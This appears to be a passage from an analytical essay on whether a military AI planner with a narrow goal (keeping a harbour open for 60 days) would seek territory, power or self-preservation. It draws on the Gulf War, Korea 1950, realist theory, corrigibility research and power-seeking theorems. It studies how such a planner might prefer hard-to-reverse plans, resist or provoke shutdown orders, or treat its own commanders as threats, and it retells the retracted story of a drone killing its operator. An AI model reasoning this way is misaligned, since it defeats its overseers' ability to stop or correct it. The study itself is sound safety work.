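Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990. The White House's *National Security Directive 54* (1991), a top-secret order that President George H. W. Bush signed on 15 January, authorised American forces to drive the Iraqis out. It lists both what Bush wanted from the war and what he wanted the forces to destroy. Clausewitz draws the same distinction in *Absolute and Real War*, a chapter of *On War*, between what a government wants to attain *by* a war, its final object, and what it wants to attain *in* the war, an intermediate aim.

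| What Bush ordered | Role in the plan |
|---|---|
| Get all Iraqi forces out of Kuwait and restore its government | Ends with a clear finish |
| Protect American citizens abroad; promote the security and stability of the Gulf | Ends with no clear finish |
| Defend Saudi Arabia and other Gulf states; prevent missile launches | Means, though close to the end of Gulf security |
| Destroy Iraq's chemical, biological and nuclear capabilities and its command and communications; eliminate the Republican Guards as an effective force | Means written as ends |
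| Drive Iraqi forces from Kuwait, break their will and encourage them to defect | Means tied directly to the withdrawal |
| Make every reasonable effort to limit coalition casualties and civilian harm | Limits on the means |
| Leave Iraq's borders as they are | Limit on the ends |

Three days later, the White House's *Letter to Congressional Leaders on the Persian Gulf Conflict* (1991) publicly stated much the same aims, including Iraq's withdrawal and the return of Kuwait's government.

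Destroying Iraq's forces in Kuwait passes the usefulness test fairly easily if the aim is to get Iraq out. Bush had tried economic sanctions and saw no persuasive evidence that they would work in time. He also thought that waiting would make the eventual fighting costlier and strain the coalition. The case for destroying the Republican Guards, Iraq's best troops, is less clear. Weakening them helped as long as they could fight for Kuwait or counter-attack. But Bush listed their elimination as a separate task, and a planner that scored points for each task would have had reason to keep attacking them after Kuwait was free.

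Iraq retaliated almost at once with its surviving weapons. On 17 January the president's press secretary, Fitzwater (1991), announced in *Statement by Press Secretary Fitzwater Confirming Iraqi Missile Attacks on Israel* that Iraq had fired missiles into Israel and Saudi Arabia, even though coalition forces were attacking the missile sites. The attacks on Israel endangered the coalition, because its Arab members might have left if Israel had entered the war. Bush had planned for this in his directive, which committed the United States to respond with force if Iraq attacked Israel and to discourage Israel from joining in. Israel stayed out and the coalition held, so the retaliation did harm but did not make the campaign self-defeating.

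Bush suspended offensive operations on 28 February, Kuwaiti time, about 100 hours after the ground offensive began. Kuwait was free, and coalition troops held part of southern Iraq but had not marched on Baghdad. Saddam Hussein was still in power, parts of the Republican Guards had escaped, and Iraq still had chemical weapons. The coalition stopped fighting after it had achieved the ends with a clear finish, but before it had completed several of the means. In April the UN Security Council required Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons under international supervision. Iraq often obstructed the inspectors, but the arrangement depended on the kind of collaboration Schelling had in mind, since it needed a government in Baghdad that could accept the terms.

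The Gulf War can help test whether destruction was useful for a limited aim, but humans made all these choices, so it is not evidence about how an AI planner would behave. Whether destruction was useful also depends on the aim. More destruction after 28 February would have added little to the liberation of Kuwait. It might have done more for the stability of the Gulf, since surviving Guard units helped Saddam Hussein crush uprisings that spring and the United States went to war with him again in 2003. But the 2003 war removed him and was followed by years of violence, so it is hard to say that stability required going further in 1991.

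Bush also directed that a much larger aim, replacing Iraq's leaders, would become an explicit objective if Iraq used chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, supported terrorism against the coalition, or destroyed Kuwait's oil fields. National Security Archive's *Iraq and Weapons of Mass Destruction* highlights the first of these conditions. Making the aim conditional follows Schelling's logic, because leaders who expect the coalition to overthrow them anyway have less reason to hold back. But the order was secret, so it could deter Iraq's leaders only if they learned of the threat some other way. Iraq did not use chemical weapons against the coalition, for whatever reason, but its troops set fire to more than 600 Kuwaiti oil wells. Bush still stopped short of Baghdad. An executing planner with the oil-field condition as a fixed rule would have changed its war aim from freeing Kuwait to overthrowing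 Iraq's government when the wells burned.

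## When does taking territory and resources serve a limited war aim?

A planner that bombs a missile battery can bring its aircraft home the same day, but if it captures the ground under the battery, it has to keep troops there to stop the neighbour from moving in another. Because occupying ground usually takes more resources than bombing it, the planner needs a benefit that bombing can't provide. Capturing ground might remove the enemy's firing positions, add distance and warning time, yield supplies or industry, or give the government something to trade.

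### What each use is worth in 60 days

Suppose the batteries near the harbour have a range of 100 km and the strait is 40 km wide. Launchers can hit the docks only from a coastal strip 60 km deep. Troops who cleared that strip would end the danger from those missiles on the day they finished. If the landing took three weeks to prepare and two weeks to fight, the harbour would benefit for 25 days. But if the neighbour bought missiles with a range of 300 km, the strip would have to be 260 km deep. Taking firing positions can therefore be worthwhile within a short mission against artillery or short-range rockets, but hardly ever against long-range missiles.

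Depth is much less useful here. A 60 km buffer gives a day's warning of an army that advances 60 km a day, but only a minute's warning of a missile that covers a kilometre a second. The buffer also has to exist before the attack it is meant to slow, and the attack on the harbour has already begun. A planner with a 60-day objective has almost no use for depth, though a government that expects another war in ten years may still want it.

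How soon a captured resource helps depends largely on its type. A captured fuel depot can help within days, if the retreating army hasn't burned it. A captured refinery needs crude oil, repairs and willing workers, and may produce nothing useful before day 60.

Territory taken as a bargaining chip helps only once a deal is made, which can take months. American troops captured Mexico City in September 1847, but the two governments did not sign the treaty that returned it until February 1848. The harbour commander might seize a small port and return it for a truce, provided the neighbour believes he will leave. Taking ground can also help when a settlement lets each side keep what it holds. In the Korean armistice talks, according to The Diplomat's *The Use and Misuse of History* (2024), Mao Zedong first wanted the pre-war border as the dividing line, but later accepted the American demand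 to use the existing front. But those talks lasted two years, far longer than the two months the harbour planner has.

### Power as a means to survival

The political scientist John Mearsheimer makes the strongest general case for expansion in his theory of offensive realism. In *Mearsheimer's World*, Snyder (2002) lists the theory's assumptions: no authority stands above states, great powers can all do each other some harm, none can be certain what the others intend, survival is their main goal, and they act rationally. Mearsheimer concludes that a great power should gain as much power as it can and ideally dominate its region. This is close to instrumental convergence with states in place of machines, since a state has to survive to achieve whatever other goals it has.

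Mearsheimer's main opponent, Kenneth Waltz, agrees that survival comes first. He writes that "only if survival is assured can states safely seek such other goals" as profit and power. But he thinks states mostly try to keep their position and stop seeking more power once they are reasonably secure, a view called defensive realism. Snyder argues that Mearsheimer's conclusion depends on an unstated assumption, that states value security very highly. He describes Waltz's states as "satisficers", which settle for enough, and Mearsheimer's as "maximizers". Waltz and Mearsheimer therefore disagree about something very like the maximising premise.

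Mearsheimer argues that a state should build up surplus power while it can, because nobody can tell how much will be enough in future. Bostrom's paperclip agent keeps recounting its paperclips for a similar reason. Yet even Mearsheimer's power-maximising states often don't expand. They do so only when the benefits clearly exceed the burdens and risks, and they wait if someone blocks them. Mearsheimer wrote in a 1990 article that the burdens of expansion usually overtake its benefits before a state achieves domination. Snyder argues that a state seeks more security only while the extra safety is worth more than anything else it could get with the same resources. Waltz expects more security to stop being worth it early on, but Mearsheimer thinks a state with a marked advantage has both more ability and more incentive to keep going.

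Defensive realists reply that expansion makes enemies. Jervis (1978) explains in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* that many steps a state takes to make itself safer make others less safe. A buffer zone can alarm anyone who has a stake in the area, fears the precedent or feels more exposed. Stephen Van Evera, another defensive realist, adds that leaders have often thought conquest was easier than it was, and have started wars on that belief. Mearsheimer answers that sensible states would stop competing if aggression always defeated itself, and he offers historical data to show that attackers often succeed.

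Both theories concern great powers that want to survive indefinitely, so neither settles what the harbour planner should do. The planner gains nothing from regional dominance that arrives in ten years. Mearsheimer's argument would apply better if the government had carelessly asked for the harbour to be "safe" without setting a date. Even then, the planner would have to weigh any gain in safety against the threat from the enemies it made.

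### What an occupier can extract

Liberman (1996), in *Does Conquest Pay?*, found that a ruthless occupier can profit from an industrial society by repressing opposition and forcing people to collaborate. A more developed economy offers more to take and gives the occupier more ways to apply pressure. He studied the German occupations of both world wars, the Allied occupation of Germany's Ruhr district in the 1920s, the Japanese empire and the Soviet bloc. Many scholars had expected nationalism to make occupying any modern country cost more than it yielded. Liberman's estimate, which he considered conservative, was that a conquered country is worth half as much economically as a committed ally.

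Conquest failed to pay in some of his cases because the occupier lacked the will to coerce, cared more about strategy than revenue, held a territory that was too poor, or had too little time for its economic plans to work. A 60-day mission is too short for conquest to pay, whatever the other conditions. Because making conquest pay takes ruthlessness, a commander who refuses to use hunger or mass arrests to make a city work has less to gain from holding it. The worry is that a planner whose objective omits the inhabitants has no reason to avoid these methods, so it would overvalue the city by its commander's standards. Leaving the inhabitants out of the objective (the omission premise) therefore helps make taking the city useful (the usefulness premise).

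Liberman's critics look at consequences outside the occupied country. *Vassals can be good for you*, a review in Times Higher Education, calls his book clever but unconvincing. It points out that Japan's expansion into Southeast Asia led to a clash with the much stronger United States, and that Soviet control of Eastern Europe led to NATO, an arms race and a wider competition that the Soviet system could not sustain. Jervis notes that Japan had expanded partly to secure supplies for wartime. It gained access to oil and rubber but brought on a war that it lost. An occupation can therefore be profitable locally and still leave the occupier worse off if a third party joins the other side.

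### Why one line of defence leads to another

Captured ground itself needs protection. If the harbour commander puts troops and fuel dumps on the mainland coast, the neighbour's artillery can shell them from the next ridge, so the planner has a reason to take the ridge. Jervis quotes the British statesman Arthur Balfour, who complained that every five years or so he found a new area that Britain had to guard to protect the "gateways of India". Balfour said the gateways kept moving further from India, and he did not know how far west the General Staff would bring them.

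A British army memorandum of 1903, which Jervis also discusses, shows how leaving out an option can push planners towards expansion. It was about building a railway towards Seistan, near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. If only Britain built one, Britain would gain a defensive advantage. If only Russia did, Russia would gain an offensive one. If both did, each would have spent a good deal of money for nothing. The memorandum favoured building but never mentioned the case in which neither country built. Planning software would have the same bias if its simulations excluded mutual restraint by treating the enemy's advance as certain.

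Territory becomes harder to hold and supply as it expands. Troops holding a half-circle of 60 km radius around their landing beach have a front of about 190 km and about 5,700 square kilometres to police. At 120 km, the front doubles to about 380 km, but the area quadruples to about 22,600 square kilometres. Trucks must also drive twice as far to the front, so the same number can deliver only about half as much each day. If the inhabitants resist, the planner needs still more soldiers to guard the roads.

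A planner that predicts all this correctly will stop when taking more ground would lose more open days than it saves. But it counts a loss only if the loss affects the harbour. Soldiers who die guarding a distant road reduce its score only if it would have needed them for the mission before day 60. A planner with plenty of spare troops might therefore keep taking ground well after its commander would have stopped, until it reached the limits of its forces.

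### Korea, 1950

In June 1950, North Korea invaded the South across the 38th parallel, which divided them. The UN Security Council called on members to help the South "repel the armed attack" and restore peace and security in the area. *U.S. Courses of Action in Korea* (Allison and Emmerson, 1950), a State Department draft from August, still gave this as the military objective of the mainly American UN command. By the end of September, the invasion had failed. The UN commander, General Douglas MacArthur, had landed behind the North Koreans at Incheon and recaptured Seoul, and President Truman had authorised him to cross the parallel and destroy what was left of the North's army. The aim soon grew to uniting Korea.

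Truman's advisers had a serious reason to continue. *(Mis)interpreting Threats* (Ovodenko, 2007) reports that the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the secretary of state, Dean Acheson, thought rescuing the South would have been for nothing if the North could invade again after UN troops left. Their reasoning supports advancing further and removing the threat permanently, and it relies on the open-ended part of the aim, restoring security.

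Chinese troops entered Korea in the second half of October and drove the UN forces back south. Seoul fell again in January 1951, and the fighting continued until July 1953, when the two sides agreed on a line close to the prewar border. South Korea survived, so the original aim did not fail. But the advance put a nearly complete success at risk and prolonged the war by more than two and a half years, so on balance it lowered the chance of achieving that aim.

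Historians disagree about whether crossing the 38th parallel caused China to intervene. The older Western view was that China would have stayed out if the UN had stopped there. Donggil Kim (2018), in *China's Intervention in the Korean War Revisited*, uses Chinese and Russian documents to dispute this. Mao was eager to send troops in July and August, when the North was winning and no UN soldier was near the parallel. After Incheon, he became much more hesitant. He declined Stalin's request for troops on 2 October, and on 4 October most participants at a party leadership meeting opposed sending any. On 12 October, Mao told Stalin again that China would stay out, but the leadership reversed the decision the next day. Kim argues that the leadership expected the UN to halt between Pyongyang and Wonsan once Chinese troops arrived, which would give China a buffer in the north without a fight.

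This evidence rules out the view that China intervened simply because UN forces crossed the 38th parallel, but it does not show that the advance was harmless. By October, many Chinese leaders wanted to avoid the war unless it became absolutely necessary, and a UN halt would have strengthened their case. China was also trying to gain a buffer, and the two sides could not both have one in the same place.

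American officials knew that China might intervene. Early in September, Lay (1950) circulated a draft by the National Security Council's staff, *United States Courses of Action With Respect to Korea*. The staff wrote that Chinese entry "cannot be excluded", and would have allowed operations in the North only if no major Soviet or Chinese force had entered, announced that it would enter or threatened to oppose the UN there. In a memorandum of 8 September, which Ovodenko cites, the CIA counted 210,000 Chinese troops across the border in Manchuria. In the early hours of 3 October, Premier Zhou Enlai told the Indian ambassador that China would fight if American troops crossed into the North. Under the staff's conditions, that threat was a reason to stop. The State Department's China office warned against treating it as a bluff, and another official suggested sending only South Korean troops north.

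Most senior officials expected China to stay out. Many of them distrusted the Indian ambassador, and they believed China's best moment to enter had passed in August, during the defence of the far south. Acheson thought a Chinese attack would be "sheer madness". They were overconfident, but no one could have been sure, since Mao himself was still refusing to intervene on 12 October.

Some invented figures show how much depended on that forecast. Suppose that halting at the parallel gave the South a 70 percent chance of staying secure for several years. Advancing gave it 95 percent if China stayed out and 40 percent if China came in. If c is the chance of Chinese entry, the advance helps only when:

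0.95 × (1 − c) + 0.40 × c > 0.70

Advancing gives the better chance of security when c is below about 45 percent. A planner that put c at 20 percent would expect an 84 percent chance of security from advancing, so it would advance. One that put c at 60 percent would expect only a 62 percent chance, so it would halt. If the objective had been only to get the North Koreans out of the South, advancing would have gained little at any value of c. This calculation also leaves out the risk of a general war with China or the Soviet Union. The council's staff considered avoiding such a war more important than ending the division of Korea.

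Two of the four uses of territory can serve a limited aim like the harbour's. Taking firing positions can be worthwhile if the weapons have a short range and the troops can reach the positions early. Taking ground to trade can work if the other side is ready to negotiate and expects to get it back. Neither helps much if the landing brings a powerful ally of the neighbour into the war. Captured fuel may help, but industry and strategic depth would come too late to be useful. A planner that recommended conquering the mainland for either would probably be working from a bad forecast or a longer objective than its commander intended.

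## What would a planner treat as a threat to its mission, including its own commanders?

A planner that scores plans by how many days the harbour stays open counts anything that lowers the expected number as a loss. That includes decisions by its own government as well as missiles, mines and foreign troops, because the score has no separate category for enemies.

Suppose it is day 20, and the planner expects the harbour to be open for 34 of the remaining 40 days. The figures below are invented.

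| What happens on day 20 | Open days still expected | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| The operation goes on as planned | 34 | 0 |
| A neutral country ships the neighbour new missiles | 24 | 10 |
| Jamming cuts the planner off from its ships for ten days | 30 | 4 |
| A missile destroys the planner's computers, and officers plan by hand | 32 | 2 |
| A ceasefire closes the harbour for 14 days of talks | 22 | 12 |
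| The government changes the aim and sends half the escorts elsewhere | 24 | 10 |
| The government orders the operation to stop | 13 | 21 |

On these figures, the order to stop reduces the number of open days more than anything the neighbour or its suppliers do. The government may have a good reason for the order, such as preventing a wider war, but the objective counts only open days, so the planner gives that benefit no weight. If ships could sail freely under a ceasefire, however, the planner would expect 40 open days instead of 34. If the government had asked for destroyed batteries instead of open days, even that ceasefire would lower the score.

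A loss gives the planner a reason to act only if the usefulness premise also holds. It might not hold for sinking the neutral country's freighters, since that could bring the country into the war and close the harbour for good.

A planner that only ranks plans cannot disobey anyone, but the same incentive can distort its ranking. Suppose the staff have told it there is a 30 percent chance that the government will call off the operation on day 20. The escort plan yields 51 open days if it runs to the end and about 30 if the government stops it, for an average of about 45. A landing that the government could not easily reverse yields 48 either way. The planner ranks the landing first only because the landing is hard to call off.

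### Staying in operation and keeping the objective

Like Omohundro's chess robot, a maximiser can have a reason to protect its goal as well as itself. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) add in *Corrigibility* that it has this reason even if it understands that its programmers meant to give it a different goal.

A planner's incentive to stay in operation depends on who would take over. In the table, losing the planner means only two fewer open days, because officers can do most of its work. If an identical planner were ready in another bunker, no days would be lost. The incentive to keep its objective depends on how the new aim would affect the old one, and in the table a change of aim means ten fewer open days. So a planner with a good backup might have almost no reason to protect its own computers but considerable reason to prevent a change of aim.

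A planner can also have no incentive to preserve either itself or its aim. Suppose it must keep the harbour open until day 20 and then hand over to a human staff, and nothing after the handover affects its score. On day 20, it gains nothing by continuing to run or by influencing what the staff do next. If the score covered all 60 days, the planner would still gain from having successors who wanted the harbour open, even if it had no reason to keep running itself. On day 10, it would have both incentives under either version of the task, because losing its computers or its aim would mean fewer open days before the handover.

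In *Shutdown-seeking AI*, Goldstein and Robinson (2024) propose building AI systems whose only final goal is to be shut down. Such a system would have no reason to survive for long, which means survival isn't useful for every goal. One objection is that the system might manipulate people into shutting it down. Goldstein and Robinson argue that designers can overcome this problem. But it would be worse with an armed planner, which could get itself shut down quickly by doing something terrible.

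### Colonel Hamilton's drone

The best-known story about a military AI turning on its own side comes from a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London on 23 and 24 May 2023, which Robinson and Bridgewater (2023) reported in *Highlights from the RAeS Future Combat Air & Space Capabilities Summit*. Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, described training a drone "in simulation" to find and destroy surface-to-air missiles, with a human operator approving each attack. According to Verdict's *Claim that drone chose to kill its operator denied*, he said that the operator sometimes refused approval, but the drone "got its points by killing that threat", so it killed the operator. Gizmodo quotes the next part of the story, in which the drone loses points for killing the operator and destroys the communication tower instead.

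None of this happened, even in simulation. The Society added a correction to its report that said Hamilton "mis-spoke" and had been describing a hypothetical thought experiment from outside the military. PC Gamer's *Rogue simulated AI drone never turned on its masters after all* quotes him as saying "We've never run that experiment", though he still thought the outcome plausible. Daily Kos' *AI Drone Operator Frags Its Commanding Officer* (2023) quotes more of the correction, including his statement that the air force had not tested any weaponised AI in this way, "real or simulated".

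The story is therefore no evidence about how drones behave. It does illustrate the omission premise, because the imaginary drone earns points for destroying missiles and none for obeying. But in the Society's original wording, which Willison (2023) preserves, the human gave the final "go/no go". If the drone needed a "go" before it could attack, killing the operator would gain it nothing, because no further permission would come. The story makes sense only if the drone may attack when it gets no answer. The drone must also be able to predict how the operator's death would affect its score, or learn this by trial and error. A program that only picks out missile launchers in radar images could do neither.

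The part about the tower is more useful because it shows that deducting points for killing the operator removed only one way of avoiding a refusal. The drone still scored more when it wasn't refused.

### Corrigibility and the stop button

The Pentagon's 2020 AI principles require that its systems be "governable", which, Worldcrunch explains, means that a human can turn the AI off if it goes rogue. An off switch by itself doesn't change what a planner gains by staying on. Soares and colleagues wanted to remove the incentive to stay on, and they call a system corrigible if it cooperates with correction. At a minimum, it tolerates attempts to alter or stop it, does not deceive or manipulate its programmers, repairs or reports broken safety measures, and stays correctable as it changes or builds other systems.

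They reject adding a penalty for each kind of resistance, because the system would still gain by finding a kind that the penalties did not cover. They compare such penalties to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element.

Their formal model is a maximiser with a stop button. It receives one score for normal work and another for shutting down when someone presses the button. The harbour planner expects 34 more open days if it continues. If obeying an order to stop scores 13, the planner gains by preventing the order. If obeying scores 50, it gains by provoking the order, perhaps by doing something alarming. Only a score of 34 removes both incentives, and that number changes whenever the forecast does.

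Utility indifference, a method that Stuart Armstrong developed, adjusts the value automatically. Let S be the score for shutting down properly. After an order to stop, the planner receives:

S + E[open days | no order] − E[S | order]

On average, this equals what the planner would have expected without an order, so the planner will not give up even an hour of open harbour to make an order less likely. Soares and colleagues prove that the agent acts beforehand as if nobody will ever press the button. That would correct the earlier ranking, with the escort plan scoring 51 and the landing 48, and the planner would get no benefit from the landing being hard to call off.

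But a planner that acts as if no shutdown order will come has no reason to prepare for one. If mines with a remote off switch take an hour longer to lay, it will choose mines without one. Soares and colleagues give the example of an agent that writes software for construction machinery and will not make the machines obey a shutdown command if doing so makes its task even slightly harder.

The compensation can also reward an agent for "managing the news". In one example, an agent gets 10 points if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, so it expects 5. If the agent builds an arm that presses its stop button on tails, the button stays unpressed only on heads, so the compensation for a press rises to 10. The agent then expects 10 points whichever way the coin lands. In the same way, a planner could gain by arranging for its government to stop the war whenever the war went badly.

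Later work repairs some of this. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) found that a system may still gain by avoiding the point where someone may press the button if the designers base its compensation on what it expects once it has reached that point. *Human Control* (2023) discusses a variant called causal indifference, which improves on Armstrong's method by giving an agent a reason to stay ready for shutdown and to avoid building subordinate systems that would ignore it. But it reports that no algorithm yet meets all the criteria that Soares and colleagues set. *Absolutist AI* (2023) drops indifference. Its agent would prefer to continue but has a duty not to interfere with the button and a duty to comply. The designers then have to define both duties precisely and train the system to keep them, because it would still have a motive to look for loopholes.

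All of these methods must also define what stopping means. Soares and colleagues ask whether an agent halfway through constructing a building should immediately give up control of its machinery, which might endanger people nearby. A war planner with aircraft in the air and troops on a beach has the same problem. An instant halt could kill the aircrews and troops, while an instruction to finish safely could keep the operation going for weeks.

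### Uncertainty about what the commander wants

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, give the machine a reason to want human correction. In their model, a robot can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait while a human decides whether to switch it off. The robot is trying to maximise the human's utility but is unsure what that is. Let U be the plan's value to the human, with zero for switching off. A rational human permits the plan only if U is positive, so for the robot:

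value of waiting = E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

Suppose the harbour planner thinks there is an 80 percent chance that bombing is worth 10 to the government and a 20 percent chance that it is worth −20 because the government fears a wider war. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4. Waiting for approval has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8, because the government will veto the bombing in the bad case. The planner therefore does better by letting its commander stop it, even though it thinks approval is likely.

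This result does not hold when the planner is certain of a fixed war aim. Suppose its only objective is open days, and it is sure that bombing would add two. The commander refuses half of such proposals because he fears a wider war. Waiting for his approval then yields one open day on average, while acting at once yields two. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that when the robot is certain of the plan's value, waiting is optimal only if the human is rational, meaning that he approves exactly those plans with positive value. By the planner's measure, a commander who gives up two open days to avoid a wider war is making a mistake. The planner learns nothing about its aim from his refusal, so, like a lightning strike on the control room, the refusal counts only as something that stops the plan.

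A planner can be certain of its aim but uncertain about the facts. Suppose the commander refuses to allow bombing because he has a secret report that the neighbour would respond by mining the channel. His refusal is then evidence that bombing would reduce the number of days the channel is open, and a planner that knew he might have such reports would have some reason to wait. But an order to stop for the sake of an alliance gives the planner no such evidence, and a government needs its planner to obey that order too.

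The designers could instead treat the written war aim as evidence of what the government wants. That assumes a machine that already works for the government's interests, and *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) calls building one a difficult open problem. The paper proposes rewriting any goal so that the agent accepts updates to it, which would suit a war aim better if it works. The planner could also be too uncertain about the aim. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot with more doubt than the evidence warrants produces less value, and that the loss grows with the number of options, which would be large for a planner that searches thousands of plans.

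They also accept that a machine should not always defer. For example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't let the child switch it off. In war, the enemy might forge an order to stop, so a planner needs some way to check who sent it. But a planner that also judges whether the order is wise can overrule a genuine commander, which checking the sender alone would not allow.

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, argues that the usual argument that AI would resist shutdown overlooks the information in a request to stop. His dog would rather eat something disgusting off the ground than leave it, but drops it when told to. Similarly, an emphatic request to stop should make an AI system think it more likely that continuing would be catastrophic, and many systems would then prefer to stop. This is a good reply to claims about AI in general, since a catastrophe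 would set back many goals. It is a weaker reply in the case of the harbour planner, because learning that a wider war is coming would change the planner's choice only if that war would close the harbour before day 60, or if its objective counts the war itself as a loss.

### No preference about when to stop

The philosopher Elliott Thornley defines the shutdown problem as designing agents that shut down when someone presses a shutdown button, don't try to prevent or cause the pressing, and otherwise pursue their goals competently. He proposes training agents to have preferences only between courses of events in which they run for the same length of time. If an ordinary maximiser is indifferent between a short run and a long one, a slight improvement to either will make it prefer that one. Thornley's agent has no preference between the two, however much either improves.

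Suppose the planner can either allow an order to stop on day 20 or divert some effort into resisting it. Either way, it might stop on day 20 or run to day 60. The figures are total open days.

| | If it stops on day 20 | If it runs to day 60 | Chance of stopping on day 20 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow the order | 30 | 51 | 90% | 32 |
| Resist the order | 29 | 50 | 10% | 48 |

An ordinary maximiser resists the order because it expects a value of 48 from resisting and 32 from allowing it. Thornley's planner ignores the chances of stopping early or late and compares the two options separately for each case. Allowing the order gives 30 rather than 29 if it stops early, and 51 rather than 50 if it stops late, so it allows the order. This works even if the planner's aim is badly wrong, because it doesn't have to care about the commander's wishes. But resisting must set back its aim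 at least slightly, which Thornley thinks is almost always true.

He also distinguishes shutdown from destruction, which matters more for a war planner than for most machines. Designers can define shutdown as receiving a particular signal, so a planner could have no preference about when its commander switches it off and still protect its computers from missiles.

Thornley accepts that such agents can be reckless. Because the planner ignores its effect on the chance of being stopped, it would choose an atrocious raid that added one open day however long the planner ran before shutdown, even if the raid made its government certain to shut it down that evening. He answers that people can then switch the agent off and retrain it. That is reasonable for an agent that steals money, but retraining a war planner would not undo the raid.

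The evidence so far comes from very simple agents. Thorstad describes work by Carissa Cullen and colleagues (2026), who trained agents to collect coins on small grids. The agents learned to choose at random between shorter and longer games and to collect nearly as many coins as possible in whichever length they got. Thorstad objects that this wastes coins. In his example, pressing a button extends the game from two moves to five and brings more coins within reach, yet the trained agent often doesn't press it. The more coins the longer game offers, the larger the loss, with no upper limit. He doubts that this loss is justified until there is better evidence that machines would resist shutdown in catastrophic situations. An armed force might reasonably accept some loss of performance to keep control of weapons.

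### A machine with no fear of death

*The danger of AI in war*, an opinion article in The Strategist, argues instead that military AI is dangerous because it lacks the human instinct for self-preservation, which "opens the door for diplomacy". The article begins with wargames in which AI models escalated more readily than humans, but it gives no evidence that a missing survival instinct was the cause.

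A planner can protect itself as a means to its goal without valuing survival for its own sake. The harbour planner has a reason to guard its computers until day 60, since losing them would mean fewer open days. It has no reason to care what happens to them, or to anyone else, on day 61. An enemy's threat to flatten both capitals on day 61 would give a human government a strong reason to negotiate, but it would not change the planner's score. So the same narrow objective can produce both worries.

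Giving the planner a stake in its own survival might make it more cautious about nuclear war, but it would also give it another reason to resist being switched off. The designers would do better to include the survival of people on both sides in its objective and leave out the planner's own survival.

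## What do the theorems about power-seeking prove for a war planner?

If a planner's aim is known, anyone with good forecasts can work out whether a subgoal serves that aim. Several researchers have tried to prove more generally that most goals an agent could have would give it reason to gain power or resources. If their theorems applied to war, a commander who knew neither the planner's aim nor the theatre could still expect it to seek power. How far the theorems apply depends on what "power" and "most goals" mean in the proofs.

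### Power in a small graph

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) uses Markov decision processes, which are simplified worlds made up of separate states, like the squares on a board. In each state, the agent chooses an action. Its chance of moving to each other state depends only on the present state and that action, not on how the agent got there. Every state carries a reward, and the agent tries to collect as much reward as possible over time. A discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. At γ = 0.9, a reward one step away counts 90 percent as much as one now, and a reward two steps away counts 81 percent as much.

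They define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, and measure it like this:

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V*(s) − R(s)]

V*(s) is the largest discounted total reward the agent can expect to collect starting from state s. R(s) is the reward of s itself, which the formula subtracts because the agent gets it just for being there. E is an average over the reward functions the agent might have. The fraction at the front turns the discounted total into an average per step, so an agent that could collect a reward of 1 at every later step, whichever reward function it had, would have a power of 1.

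In their main example, an agent at a fork can switch itself off, enter a room on the left or enter a room on the right, and it can never return to the fork. Each room has two states that matter. In the right-hand room, the agent can stay in either of them for as long as it likes. In the left-hand room, it can stay in only one, because it has to leave the other at the next step. If every state has a random reward between 0 and 1, their formulas give these values at γ = 0.9:

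| Position | What the agent can do from there | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Switched off | Nothing | 0.50 |
| Left-hand room | Stay in one state, or alternate between two | 0.59 |
| Right-hand room | Stay in either of two states, or move between them | 0.67 |

An agent that is off gets the off state's reward, which averages 0.5. An agent in the right-hand room can stay in the better of two states, and the larger of two random draws averages two-thirds. The average is lower in the left-hand room because the agent can collect the reward of one of its states only every other step.

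The theorems don't depend on the particular way of drawing rewards at random that produced these numbers. Turner and colleagues take any reward function and list every way of reassigning its rewards to different states. They then compare two states by counting the versions in which each has more power than the other. The first state has more options than the second if everything worthwhile that the agent can do from the second has a counterpart among the things it can do from the first. They prove that the state with more options has more power in at least as many versions as the other state does.

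The theorems prove a similar result about behaviour. If one action leads to more options than another, and the agent can reach each action's later states only by taking that action now, then the first action is optimal under at least as many of the reassigned reward functions as the second.

A simple case shows why. Suppose there is no left-hand room, and the rewards for the off state and the two states on the right are 3, 2 and 1 in some order. In two of the six possible orders, the off state has the 3, so a patient agent switches itself off. In the other four, it goes right. Turner and colleagues extend this reasoning to many larger environments, for an agent that cares only about its average reward over an unlimited future. In the video game Pac-Man, for example, dying leads to a single final screen, while staying alive leaves thousands of other long-run possibilities open.

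They also show that agents do not always choose the more powerful position. In another of their small graphs, going north leads to a state with power 3/4 and going north-east leads to one with power 2/3. Yet north is optimal for only a third of random reward functions, because for the rest it is a detour. Similarly, a captured port on the mainland might give the planner more options than it had before and still be out of the way for most missions.

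The proofs assume that the agent can see the whole environment and acts optimally, which is unrealistic in war. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) drop the assumption of optimal behaviour. They find power-seeking tendencies in a wide range of "retargetable" decision-makers, roughly meaning that changing their goals can redirect them towards other actions. Planning software that accepts any war aim as an input is retargetable almost by design. But the tendency is measured across all the aims that someone could enter, including many that nobody would.

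### Taking resources from places the agent doesn't value

In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) study resources directly. Their agent acts in a universe divided into regions, and its utility is the sum of the values it places on the final state of each region. Resources from one region can be used for actions in another. They define a "cheap lunch" as a plan for one region that returns all the resources it borrows and gains extra ones. An example would be a raid that returned all the landing craft it borrowed and also brought back fuel.

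Suppose the harbour planner doesn't value the mainland coast, the landing craft would otherwise be idle, and the fuel allows a better result at the harbour than any plan without it. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove that every optimal plan then takes some resources from the coast. They also prove that a planner that does value the coast still takes resources from it if the gain elsewhere is larger than the greatest difference the state of the coast could make to its utility. If the fuel adds two open days, and the objective counts the complete ruin of the coast as one lost day, the planner takes the fuel. If the objective counts ruin as five lost days, this result no longer applies, and the planner has to compare the actual damage of each raid with its benefit.

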